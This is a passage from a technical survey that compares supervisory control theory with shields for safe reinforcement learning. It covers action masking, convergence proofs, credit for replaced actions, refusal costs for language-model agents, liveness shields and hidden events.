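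In their later paper on terminating processes, Schmuck and colleagues return to the basic supervisor problem and play the game directly on the combined automaton, without a new graph or a temporal formula. The supervisor picks a set of allowed events that includes all uncontrollable ones, and the plant picks an event from it. The ordinary game of reaching a marked state doesn't fit this problem, because it treats the plant as an opponent that avoids completing its task whenever it can. Supervisory control assumes that the plant will complete the task if the supervisor leaves it a way to do so. In their ten-state example, only the two marked states are winning in the ordinary game, but a supervisor can succeed from five states, including only one of the marked states.

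Their solution treats the plant as an opponent in its choice of uncontrollable events and as a partner in completing the task. The partnership appears in their formula as the operator $\mathrm{Pre}_\exists$, which looks for at least one event that leads towards a marked state. If every permitted state is marked, this operator adds nothing, and the formula shrinks to

$$W=\nu Y.\,F\cap\mathrm{Pre}_\forall(Y),$$

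where $F$ is now the set of all permitted states. This is the standard formula for the winning region of a safety game in which the system may wait.

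## What does forbidding actions do to learning?

In classical supervisory control theory, the supervisor returns a set of allowed events and the plant produces one of them, but the model does not specify how that event is selected. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent learns to make this choice. The agent picks one of the safe actions, receives a reward and adjusts how it will pick next time, so a shield that removes actions also changes what the agent learns.

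Once choices have probabilities, the theory needs a rule for where the probability of a forbidden event goes. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, mention two rules from later work on supervisory control. One spreads the probability over the remaining events. The other keeps it as a loop, so when the forbidden event is drawn, the plant stays in the same state and draws again. Action masks spread the probability, while the loop is the only option for a language model that can repeat a refused request.

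### How an action mask works

A neural network that represents a policy usually outputs one number for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $l_1,\dots,l_n$ into probabilities. A mask sets the logits of forbidden actions to minus infinity first (in practice, to a number such as $-10^8$). Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, those actions get probability zero, and the others share the total:

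$$\pi'(a_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{allowed}}e^{l_j}}\quad\text{for every allowed action } a_i.$$

The ratios between the allowed actions stay the same.

Policy-gradient methods train the network by raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. After the agent takes action $a_j$ and receives the return $G$, these methods change the parameters in the direction $G\,\nabla\log\pi'(a_j\mid s)$. The derivative of $\log\pi'(a_j\mid s)$ with respect to the logit $l_i$ is $1-\pi'(a_i\mid s)$ for the chosen action, $-\pi'(a_i\mid s)$ for the other allowed actions and 0 for the forbidden ones.

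*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equal logits and a return of 1. When the agent picks the first action, the gradient is $(0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25)$ without a mask and $(0.67,-0.33,0,-0.33)$ with a mask that forbids the third action. The third logit does not change under the mask, so this update teaches the agent nothing about the forbidden action.

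They also prove that this is a true policy gradient. The theorem behind these methods requires only that the action probabilities be differentiable in the network's parameters. In a given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. However, this is the gradient of the masked policy $\pi'$, so training improves the agent's behaviour with the mask but may not improve its behaviour without it.

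Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need more work because there is no list of logits to edit. According to *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), an engineer can treat the restriction as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The second option requires deriving the gradient again for each learning algorithm. The gradient is unchanged for one of the paper's masks, but the researchers had to approximate it for another, which may explain why agents learned slightly more slowly with that mask.

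### Learning with and without a mask

Game-playing programs used masks long before anyone studied them closely. One well-known formulation of the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them impossible at any given moment. Huang and Ontañón tested the technique in a small strategy game where a worker gathers resources and carries them to a base, earning one point for each pickup and each delivery. The agent must first select a unit to command. A random selection is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map but one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

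They compared a mask with the usual alternative, a penalty for each invalid action. They also tested agents that trained with a mask and then had to play without it, and a "naive" mask, which restricts the agent's choices but is ignored when computing the gradient. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, over four runs of 500,000 steps.

| Map | Penalty (best of four sizes) | Mask | Mask removed after training | Naive mask |
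|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

On the larger maps, agents penalized for invalid actions learned to avoid them but hardly ever collected anything. Agents trained with the naive mask did well on reward, but their policy changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with the proper mask.

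*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer explanation of why agents do so badly without a mask. In its example, an agent walks down a corridor to a staircase, the only place where the action "descend" works. Each failed attempt in the corridor lowers the logit of "descend". Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the logit also falls at the staircase, where the agent has never been. For policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, the paper proves that after $T$ updates the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most $e^{-K_T}/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the effect of the updates.

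In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability that an agent trained without a mask would descend at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. Agents without a mask eventually recovered, and with the strongest network the final scores were fairly close, at 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The mask mainly saved training time.

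Removing the mask after training did much more harm here than in the strategy game, reducing the score from 45.6 to −0.9. Training had never required the network to tell states where an action works from states where it doesn't. Huang and Ontañón's mask covered only two of the eight parts of each action, so their agents had to learn the rest, which may be why removing the mask did less harm. Zabounidis and colleagues restored the score to 43.2 by also training the network to predict which actions are valid and using those predictions as the mask. Such predictions would be a poor replacement for a safety shield, since a wrong one could permit a dangerous action.

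### Legal moves can be unsafe

A mask based on a game's rules removes moves that the game would not carry out, but it still allows every legal move that loses. Zabounidis and colleagues also count actions with catastrophic outcomes, such as walking into lava, as invalid, but they judge this from the current state.

Opening the hot-water tank's valve at 95 litres, for example, breaks no rule at that moment, but the shield forbids it because of what could happen next. A mask includes such a ban only if an engineer computed it by looking ahead, as the safety game does. The learning algorithm handles a mask the same way whether or not it was computed by looking ahead, so a successful training run with a mask is no evidence that the mask is safe.

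### Does learning still converge?

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process, given enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield does not destroy this guarantee, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. Its states are pairs $(s,g)$ of an environment state and a shield state. With a pre-shield, the actions available in $(s,g)$ are those on the shield's list, and the transition probabilities are

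$$\mathcal{P}'\big((s,g),a,(s',g')\big)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{P}(s,a,s') & \text{if the shield moves from } g \text{ to } g',\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a post-shield, the agent can still choose any action, but an unsafe action has the same transition probabilities and reward as the safe action that replaces it. Either way, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem, so the standard convergence proofs apply.

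The argument requires that the agent can observe the shield's state. Suppose the agent controlling the tank sees only that the level is 50 litres and chooses "close". The shield overrules this action if the valve has been open for one second but allows it if the valve has been open for five. The same action in what looks like the same state then has different results depending on the past, which a Markov decision process doesn't allow. The agent doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the specification restricts only the current situation, such as "never touch a wall", and the environment state determines the state of the abstraction.

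The shield must also stay the same throughout learning. A post-shield may choose substitute actions at random, but only with fixed probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes this condition and also describes shields that relax their limits as the agent becomes more skilled. The argument does not apply to these shields while their limits are changing. It also does not help algorithms that have no convergence guarantee to begin with, which include most deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

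Even when all the conditions hold, the agent converges to the best policy for the shielded process, which might be worse than the best policy without the shield.

### When the supervisor leaves the optimum unchanged

In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) asks when an agent under a supervisor can still learn the optimum of the unrestricted problem. The usual algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state, which requires trying every such pair repeatedly. A supervisor that always forbids some action in some state makes this impossible. But a supervisor may forbid an action after one history and allow it after another that leads to the same state.

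Chen assumes a deterministic environment $G$ in which the agent can attempt every action in every state, and a specification $K$ that contains every prefix of its strings. $K$ covers $G$ if, for every non-goal state $s$ and every action $a$, $K$ contains both a history $\sigma$ that leads to $s$ and its extension $\sigma a$. By Chen's theorem, a supervisor that enforces $K$ exactly gives every state-action pair a positive chance of occurring if and only if $K$ covers $G$.

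Chen illustrates this on a 4×4 grid where the agent travels from the top left corner to the bottom right. Suppose the agent must never move right twice in a row. If it moves right from the first cell to the second, its next move can't be right. But it can also reach the second cell by going down, right and up, and then move right. A similar detour exists for every other cell, so the specification covers the grid. Suppose instead that the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there, and the specification doesn't cover the grid.

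To check coverage, Chen combines the automata of the grid and the specification. For each cell, the engineer collects the actions allowed across the combined states that contain it. If every cell other than the goal has all four actions, the specification covers the grid.

The condition suits rules about sequences of actions better than it suits safety. A rule against driving off a cliff applies however the car reached the edge, so it fails Chen's test. This may not matter much, since nobody wants the agent to learn the value of driving off. When a rule passes the test, the agent learns the optimal policy for the unrestricted problem, which may itself break the rule, for example by prescribing a right move in two neighbouring cells.

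Chen contrasts this approach with earlier work, including shielding, which he describes as forbidding an action in a state either always or never. That description isn't quite right for shields with memory. The tank's shield may forbid "close" at 50 litres on one visit and allow it on the next, depending on how long the valve has been open. Chen's theorem doesn't address controllability, because it assumes that the supervisor can forbid every action. He names uncontrollable events as the next step.

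### Who gets the credit for a replaced action?

When a post-shield replaces an action, the reward comes from an action the agent didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent credit the reward to the executed action, and they consider two ways to treat the rejected one.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent can assign the unsafe action a punishment, and so learn that it is unsafe without experiencing the harm. Or the agent can assign the unsafe action the same reward that the substitute earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, which may become part of its final policy. This does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing the action. Neither method guarantees that the trained agent is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

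Many current algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an action is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise it would attribute outcomes to actions that never took place. But when the shield replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, many unsafe actions lead to the same substitute and the same reward, so the agent can't tell a slightly unsafe action from a very unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) names this problem "action aliasing" and adds a separate critic that estimates a penalty from the action the agent proposed.

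The best weight for that penalty depends on the task. For a simulated quadrotor, only large weights made learning stable and reduced the number of interventions. In a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal, a small weight worked best because the best safe actions lie at the edge of the safe set.

Post-shields can do well despite the credit problem. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that replacing unsafe actions worked better in its benchmarks than masking them or moving them to the nearest safe action. The survey suggests telling a masked agent how much the mask has restricted it, since agents whose actions are replaced already get similar information through penalties.

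### The first shielded agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four tasks in 2017. Two of the tasks were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order.

| Task | The shield enforces | Learning algorithm | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds of 9×9 and 15×9 cells | no crashes; in the smaller grid, at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | Q-learning with a table of values | no violations and usually faster learning |
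| Car driving clockwise around a block | no crashes into walls | deep Q-network | no crashes and faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | deep Q-network | no violations and about the same score |
| Hot-water tank | no overflow, no empty tank, three seconds per valve setting | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | the same optimum in much less time |

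The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the smaller grid world, a large penalty for unsafe actions did not make up for the missing shield. The unshielded agent with that penalty never reached the maximum reward, although an agent with neither a shield nor a large penalty did.

In the larger grid world, where a second robot circled the centre, the agent found the shortest path only when it gave the post-shield a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones. Otherwise it settled on a longer path. A ranking lets the agent update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

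These conditions favored the shield. In the grid worlds it had an exact model of the environment, and in *Seaquest* it read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from the screen. The *Seaquest* result also suggests that a shield speeds up learning mainly when avoiding danger is a large part of the task.

Engineers can also train an agent without a shield and add one only at deployment. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared this with shielding from the start, and agents trained with the shield did better. A shield added later makes the agent depart from the strategy it learned. (They call a shield added at deployment a "post-shield", which in most other work means one that replaces actions.) In one example, a player must keep a ball bouncing for two minutes, with a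 penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop. An agent trained without a shield learned to keep the ball bouncing with about 48 hits, but its strategy was still unsafe despite the large penalty.

### When zero risk costs reward

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two demonstrations with a delivery drone on a grid. Both use a pre-shield and a version of PPO (a common policy-gradient algorithm) that accepts masks.

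In the first, the drone has to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to hit the delivery drone. The agent gets a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Averaged over five runs, the agents with and without a shield reach similar rewards, but the shielded agent does so in a fraction of the time and never collides. The shield handles the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the other drone.

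In the second demonstration, the danger is wind, which has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The researchers compared an agent without a shield to agents whose shields limited the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0, 3% or 5%. The agent without a shield learned the shortest route, a narrow passage close to the buildings. The agents with a 3% or 5% limit also flew between the buildings but kept a little more distance, learned faster and earned more reward than the agent without a shield. The zero-risk shield closed the passage, so the agent flew around a building and ended with a lower reward.

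The zero-risk shield worked as designed. It must exclude every sequence of gusts that ends in a crash, so it treats an unlikely gust like a certain one. Expected reward counts a crash in proportion to its probability, so the shield blocks the shortcut even though taking it earns more reward on average. The shield was just as strict in the first demonstration, but there, taking a safe route reduced the reward only slightly.

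*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also shows that moderate limits need not hurt learning. In its experiment in a grid world with slippery ground and lava, shields with limits of 1% and 0.1% both led to high rewards early in training, with few accidents. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

### When the agent can ask again

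In the classical theory, an event doesn't happen if the supervisor forbids it. Gu and Zhu study language-model agents, programs in which a language model requests actions such as running a test or releasing new software. If a supervisor refuses a request, the model gets an error message and may make another request, possibly the same one. Each attempt uses another call to the model. Gu and Zhu compute the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor in the standard way, then count how many calls or refusals an agent needs to finish its task.

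Their main example has four states: start, room, goal and fault. At the start, the agent requests "enter" with probability $a$, which leads to the room, or "direct" with probability $1-a$, which leads to the goal. In the room, it requests a forbidden action with probability $b$, which leads to the fault, or "exit" with probability $1-b$, which leads to the goal. The supervisor can refuse any of these actions. After a refusal, the agent draws again with the same probabilities.

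The room itself is safe, since the supervisor can refuse the forbidden action there as often as necessary. The maximally permissive supervisor therefore lets the agent enter. The first call always succeeds. With probability $a$ the agent is then in the room, where it needs $1/(1-b)$ calls on average before it requests "exit". The expected number of calls is

$$J_{\max}=1+\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

A stricter supervisor refuses "enter" as well. The agent stays at the start until it requests "direct", which takes

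$$J_{\text{strict}}=\frac{1}{1-a}$$

calls on average. Both supervisors are safe, and both let the agent finish. The maximally permissive one costs more calls whenever $b>a$. Counting only refusals, the expected numbers are $ab/(1-b)$ and $a/(1-a)$, and the maximally permissive supervisor is worse if $b(2-a)>1$. For $a=0.5$, the formulas give:

| $b$ | Calls, maximally permissive | Calls, stricter | Refusals, maximally permissive | Refusals, stricter |
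|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2 | 49.5 | 1 |

As $b$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. Capping the number of calls at $N$ prevents endless retries, but the agent fails if all $N$ calls fail. This happens with probability $ab^{N-1}$ under the maximally permissive supervisor and $a^N$ under the stricter one. For $a=0.5$, $b=0.99$ and $N=10$, these probabilities are about 46% and 0.1%.

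All of this is consistent with the optimality theorem for supervisors. The maximally permissive supervisor refuses as few actions as possible in each state, but it also lets the agent reach states where refusals are frequent. Earlier work on supervisory control with costs had found that the lowest-cost supervisor can be stricter than the most permissive one. Gu and Zhu add the cost of retries and show that the gap between the two has no upper bound.

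They also work out which actions to refuse. Let $J(x)$ be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state $x$, let a refusal cost 1 and let an allowed action cost $c$, which is 1 when counting calls and 0 when counting refusals. The best supervisor allows an action from $x$ to $y$, among those the maximally permissive supervisor allows, exactly when

$$c+J(y)\le 1+J(x).$$

So it refuses an action if going ahead would be worse than refusing and having the agent try again. If we count calls in the example, it lets the agent enter the room only if $b\le a$. In a larger example, an agent that releases software can run its tests and a security scan in either order, and after the tests it may ask to release too early. The rule puts the scan first if the probability of such a request is above 43/60.

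To use the rule, an engineer has to estimate how likely the agent is to request each action. A wrong estimate can make the supervisor hinder the agent more than necessary, but it can't make the supervisor unsafe, because the rule starts from a safe supervisor and only forbids more actions. The assumption that the agent draws again with the same probabilities is also strong. Gu and Zhu point out that a real language model may learn from the error message, repeat the same request every time or give up.

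They also assume that the agent doesn't see which actions the supervisor would allow, so it may have to draw repeatedly until an allowed action comes up. An action mask selects each allowed action with the same probability as this redrawing does, but needs only one draw. In the room, a masked agent would choose "exit" at once, so the maximally permissive supervisor would require $1+a$ calls on average and the stricter one exactly 1. Their ratio could therefore never exceed 2.

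## Can a shield make an agent finish its task?

The language-model agent in Gu and Zhu's example leaves the room only because it has some chance of requesting "exit". If it requested the forbidden action every time, the supervisor would refuse forever and the agent would never reach its goal. The supervisor would still be nonblocking, because it allows "exit" throughout.

Safety means an agent never does harm, nonblocking means it can always still finish its task, and liveness means it actually finishes. A delivery drone that stays parked forever is safe. It is also nonblocking as long as it could still take off and deliver its parcel, but it violates liveness.

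### A loop that a nonblocking supervisor allows

Ehlers and colleagues give an example of a system that can move back and forth between states 1 and 2, and can move from either one to state 3, its goal. The system could be a drone that flies between two waypoints and can land from either one. The supervisor can forbid any of these moves, but the drone always makes some move that is still allowed. The maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor forbids nothing, because the drone can always land, so it lets the drone fly back and forth forever.

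A supervisor can make the drone land by forbidding the flight from waypoint 2 to waypoint 1. Forbidding the opposite flight works too, and neither rule is more permissive than the other. A supervisor that counts flights can permit more. Let $S_k$ be the supervisor that allows up to $k$ flights between the waypoints and then only landing. Every $S_k$ makes the drone land, but $S_{k+1}$ permits everything $S_k$ permits plus one more flight, so no $S_k$ is the most permissive. A supervisor that permitted everything that at least one $S_k$ permits would forbid nothing, and the drone might never land.

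### Why there is no most permissive supervisor

When the requirement is nonblocking, merging supervisors produces a most permissive one. When the requirement is liveness, merging two supervisors still works, but merging infinitely many can fail.

Suppose $S$ and $S'$ both make the drone land, and every history under the merged supervisor is a history under $S$ or under $S'$. Any infinite run under the merged supervisor has infinitely many beginnings that are histories under the same original supervisor, say $S$. All shorter beginnings are then histories under $S$ too, so the whole run is possible under $S$, and the drone lands. The argument can fail with infinitely many supervisors, because each beginning may belong to a different one. For example, a sequence of $k$ flights is possible under $S_k$, but no single $S_k$ allows an endless sequence of flights.

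Ehlers and colleagues prove a general version for finite-state controllers. At each step, the controller reads a request signal and decides whether to give a grant. The specification requires it to give infinitely many grants, whatever the requests are. The result covers any such controller that meets the specification, including one that leaves several choices open at each step.

1. There is a number $b$ such that the controller always gives its first grant within $b$ steps. Otherwise it could run for longer than its number of states without a grant, so it would pass through some state twice. It could then repeat that loop forever and never grant.
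2. A second controller that grants at every $(b+1)$th step also satisfies the specification.
3. The first controller never waits $b+1$ steps for its first grant, so it excludes what the second one does. It is therefore not maximally permissive.

More memory only raises $b$. Even a supervisor with unlimited memory can't be the most permissive. After any history, some correct controller waits one more step without a grant, so the most permissive supervisor would always have to permit that step. It would therefore permit waiting forever.

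A deadline removes the problem because it turns the requirement into a safety property, such as "grant at least once every 100 steps", which has a most permissive supervisor. Designers who know what delay is acceptable should also specify it because a requirement without a deadline is very weak. Ehlers and colleagues point out that a coffee machine that must "eventually" serve each order could take longer with every cup and still meet the requirement. The only reason synthesis tools don't build such a machine is that it would need infinitely many states.

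### Supervisors for plants that run forever

Supervisory control theory began with finite strings, which cannot express what happens in the long run. Ramadge extended controllability to infinite strings in *Some tractable supervisory control problems for discrete-event systems modeled by Büchi automata* (1989). Let $A$ be the set of infinite event sequences that the plant can produce, and let $K$ be a nonempty subset of it. As Schmuck and colleagues state the result in their 2019 comparison, a nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly $K$ if and only if

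$$\overline{K}E_{uc}\cap\overline{A}\subseteq\overline{K}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K=\mathrm{clo}(K)\cap A.$$

The bar again denotes the set of finite prefixes, and $\mathrm{clo}(K)$ is the set of infinite sequences whose prefixes all belong to $\overline{K}$. The first condition is ordinary controllability. The second is needed because a supervisor influences an infinite sequence only through its decisions after finite prefixes, as *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems with Infinite Behavior* (2017) explains. If the supervisor permits every prefix of a sequence that the plant can produce, it permits the whole sequence.

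Unions preserve the first condition but not always the second. For the drone, let $K_k$ contain the sequences with at most $k$ flights before landing. After landing, the model repeats an idle event forever, so that all sequences are infinite. Each $K_k$ satisfies both conditions. The union of all the $K_k$ contains every sequence in which the drone lands. The endless flight is not in this union, but every prefix of it is a prefix of some sequence in the union, so the second condition fails.

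It fails only because $A$ contains the endless flight. Schmuck and colleagues use an example to show how much depends on $A$. Their plant can either take a detour and come back or go on to a state $s$, and the specification requires it to visit $s$ again and again.

| What the plant does if nobody interferes | Can the supervisor forbid the detour? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| always returns to $s$ eventually | yes | the most permissive supervisor allows the detour every time |
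| may repeat the detour forever | yes | the supervisor has to stop the detours at some point |
| may repeat the detour forever | no | no supervisor exists |

In the last case, the specification passes the ordinary controllability test because the plant could still go to $s$ after any history. Thistle and Wonham (1994), in *Supervision of infinite behavior of discrete-event systems*, therefore introduced a stronger property based on what they call the controllability prefix, the set of histories after which a supervisor could take over and enforce the specification from then on. The problem has a solution if and only if the empty history belongs to this set.

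When no best supervisor exists, the theory still provides a tight upper bound on what supervisors can achieve. Schmuck and colleagues attribute this bound to Thistle and Wonham's work in an earlier version of their comparison, from 2017. For the drone, the bound is the set of all sequences that end in a landing, although no single supervisor permits them all.

The designer can then add a lower bound, a set of behaviours that the supervisor must leave possible. For example, the designer of the drone could require that up to five flights remain possible. If the lower bound lies within the upper one and satisfies the second condition, there is a supervisor whose behaviour lies between the two bounds. Such a supervisor can work in two phases. At first it only keeps the plant in states from which it can still enforce the specification. Later it allows only those controllable events that bring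 the plant closer to its goal.

### When the plant cooperates

The original theory avoids these difficulties by assuming that the plant will complete its task if the supervisor leaves it a way to do so. The ten-state example in Schmuck and colleagues' paper on terminating processes contains a loop between two unmarked states and a loop from one state back to itself. Neither loop makes the supervisor incorrect, because the theory assumes the plant will leave both on its own.

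A supervisor for such a plant never has to decide when a loop must end, so it can allow every event that leads to another winning state. A maximally permissive supervisor therefore exists for this plant, although ordinary Büchi games do not always have a most permissive strategy.

The assumption may be reasonable for a machine that always completes its jobs. It is harder to justify for a learning agent, since the agent chooses the controllable events itself. If the drone earns a reward for each flight and none for landing, it will learn to keep flying.

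### Leaving the finish to the agent

A liveness requirement, such as finishing a task, may have no maximally permissive winning strategy from which to derive a shield, so the shield must either rely on the agent to finish or sometimes force it to act.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how a shield can rely on the agent to finish the task. The shield forbids only actions that lead to states where finishing is impossible. It would stop a drone from draining its battery far from its destination, for example. To ensure that the agent does finish, one can assume that it follows an $\varepsilon$-greedy strategy, which means it usually picks the action it considers best but picks one at random with probability $\varepsilon$.

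Suppose the circling drone prefers to fly on and $\varepsilon=0.1$. With two allowed actions, it lands with probability 0.05 at each step. The probability that it is still flying after 100 steps is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and the probability that it flies forever is zero. The same reasoning works in any finite environment where the goal stays reachable, provided the environment's helpful moves also have a fixed positive probability. An adversarial environment could withhold those moves forever.

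*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) takes this approach for agents that can't observe the whole state. Its specifications require the agent to reach goal states with probability one and enter forbidden states with probability zero. The shield keeps the agent out of dead ends but can't force it to reach the goal, so here too the guarantee depends on assumptions about the agent. If engineers switch off exploration after training, the drone may circle forever, even if it reached its goal with the same shield during training.

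*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from GR(1) specifications, which have the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include rules for every step and conditions that must hold again and again. Tools can compute strategies for these specifications in polynomial time, but can need doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

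Georgescu and colleagues' shield allows every action that keeps the agent in the winning region, from which some strategy achieves the recurring goals whatever the environment does within the assumptions made about it. This guarantee is stronger than nonblocking, which requires only that some path lead to the goal, possibly with the environment's help. But they state that liveness remains achievable without being enforced. The shield doesn't make the agent follow the winning strategy, so it would also let the drone circle.

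One of their examples shows what the stronger promise requires. A mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. They add the goal that high water must always clear eventually. No strategy can guarantee this, since methane might stay in the mine forever and keep the pump off, so they also assume that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps again and again. The original model would have passed a nonblocking test because the methane could always disappear, but to pass the GR(1) check, the designers had to state their assumption that it would.

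### Shields that step in

A shield that enforces liveness without relying on the agent must sometimes make it act, and it is hard to decide when. The circling drone has not violated anything yet and might land by itself at the next step, so any intervention may come too early, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out. One approach is to penalize both violations and the shield's interference, as *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games* (Avni et al., 2019) does.

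A more recent approach uses strategy templates, which Anand, Nayak and Schmuck developed in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023). Parity games cover a broad class of specifications that combine safety and liveness. A template describes infinitely many winning strategies at once through three kinds of rules:

- The system never takes an unsafe move.
- It takes a "co-live" move only finitely often.
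- If it keeps returning to the states where a "live group" of moves starts, it takes some move of that group again and again.

For the drone, a template with one live group containing the two landing moves is enough. All the supervisors $S_k$ follow this template, and so does a drone that decides freely when to land, as long as it lands eventually. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the template restricts infinite runs instead of listing the allowed actions after each history, as a supervisor does. A drone that has circled a thousand times has therefore not yet violated the template.

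A template may leave out some winning strategies. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends the method to games where both players move at the same time. It proves that every winning strategy either follows the template or can be changed into a winning strategy that does.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turn templates into a post-shield for agents that choose their actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield counts how often the agent has taken each co-live move. For each live group, it also counts how often the agent has been in a position to take one of the group's moves since it last did so. If the agent would choose action $a$ in state $q$ with probability $\mu(a)$, the shield first computes

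$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe in } q,\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live in } q,\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H,\end{cases}$$

where $n_a$ and $n_H$ are the counts and $\gamma>0$ sets how strongly the shield intervenes. Other actions keep their values. The shield sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

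Suppose the drone's policy lands with probability 0.2 and flies on with probability 0.8, and let $\gamma=0.1$ and $\theta=0.1$. After $n$ decisions to fly on, the shield raises the probability of landing to

$$\frac{0.2+0.1\,n}{1+0.1\,n}.$$

This gives 60% after 10 such decisions and 90% after 70. At that point the probability of flying on has fallen to the threshold, so the shield removes that action and the drone must land. With $\gamma=1$, this happens after 7 decisions. A drone with this policy would almost certainly have landed by chance long before the shield forced it to, but the shield sets a latest possible landing time. Each choice of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ sets such a limit, and a smaller $\gamma$ postpones it. As with the supervisors $S_k$, there is always a more permissive setting, so no setting is the most permissive.

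Anand and colleagues prove that a run starting in the winning region always satisfies the specification if the template models the environment as an opponent, and satisfies it with probability one if the template models the environment as random. The shield requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities, and the agent's policy must give every action a positive probability.

The usual proof of minimal interference does not apply here because it relies on violations that occur after finitely many steps. Anand and colleagues instead prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the shield can be set so that it lowers the probability of each history of that length that can still lead to success by as little as the user likes. If the agent can achieve the goal from every state, its discounted return can also be kept as close as desired to the return without a shield. This is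 possible because a small $\gamma$ hardly changes the early steps and discounting gives the later ones little weight, so the agent can keep its reward by putting off the task.

The user can change $\gamma$ while the agent is running. Anand and colleagues suggest a high value when a robot's battery is low and it has to reach a charging station soon, and a low value when there is no hurry. In their demonstration, a robot on a grid collects rewards and also has to keep returning to a marked region. A higher $\gamma$ makes it return more often.

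Liveness also places stricter requirements on the model than safety does. If the abstraction includes moves that the real system can't make, a safety shield only becomes more cautious, but a liveness shield may depend on those moves to reach the goal. For example, if the abstraction includes a wind that sometimes carries the drone to its destination, the shield may let the drone wait for a gust that never comes. Anand and colleagues conclude that liveness shields need abstractions that overestimate the system's possible behaviour for safety and underestimate it for liveness, and they leave how to build them to future work.

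## What do hidden events, several supervisors and large systems cost?

The comparison between supervisors and shields has so far assumed a single device that sees every event and a model small enough to search in full. The formal reduction by Ehlers and colleagues also makes the first assumption. Real plants lack sensors for some events, spread their controllers over several sites and consist of many components. The first loss in these cases is the guarantee that a best supervisor exists.

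### Events that the supervisor cannot see

Let $P(\sigma)$ be the string that remains after deleting all hidden events from the history $\sigma$. Two histories look alike if $P(\sigma)=P(\sigma')$, and the supervisor has to make the same decision after both. A specification $K$ is observable if this never causes a conflict. For all histories $\sigma,\sigma'\in\overline{K}$ that look alike and every controllable event $e$,

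$$\sigma e\in\overline{K}\ \text{ and }\ \sigma' e\in\mathcal{L}(G)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma' e\in\overline{K}.$$

If the specification permits $e$ after one history, it must also permit $e$ after every permitted lookalike, unless the plant can't produce $e$ there.

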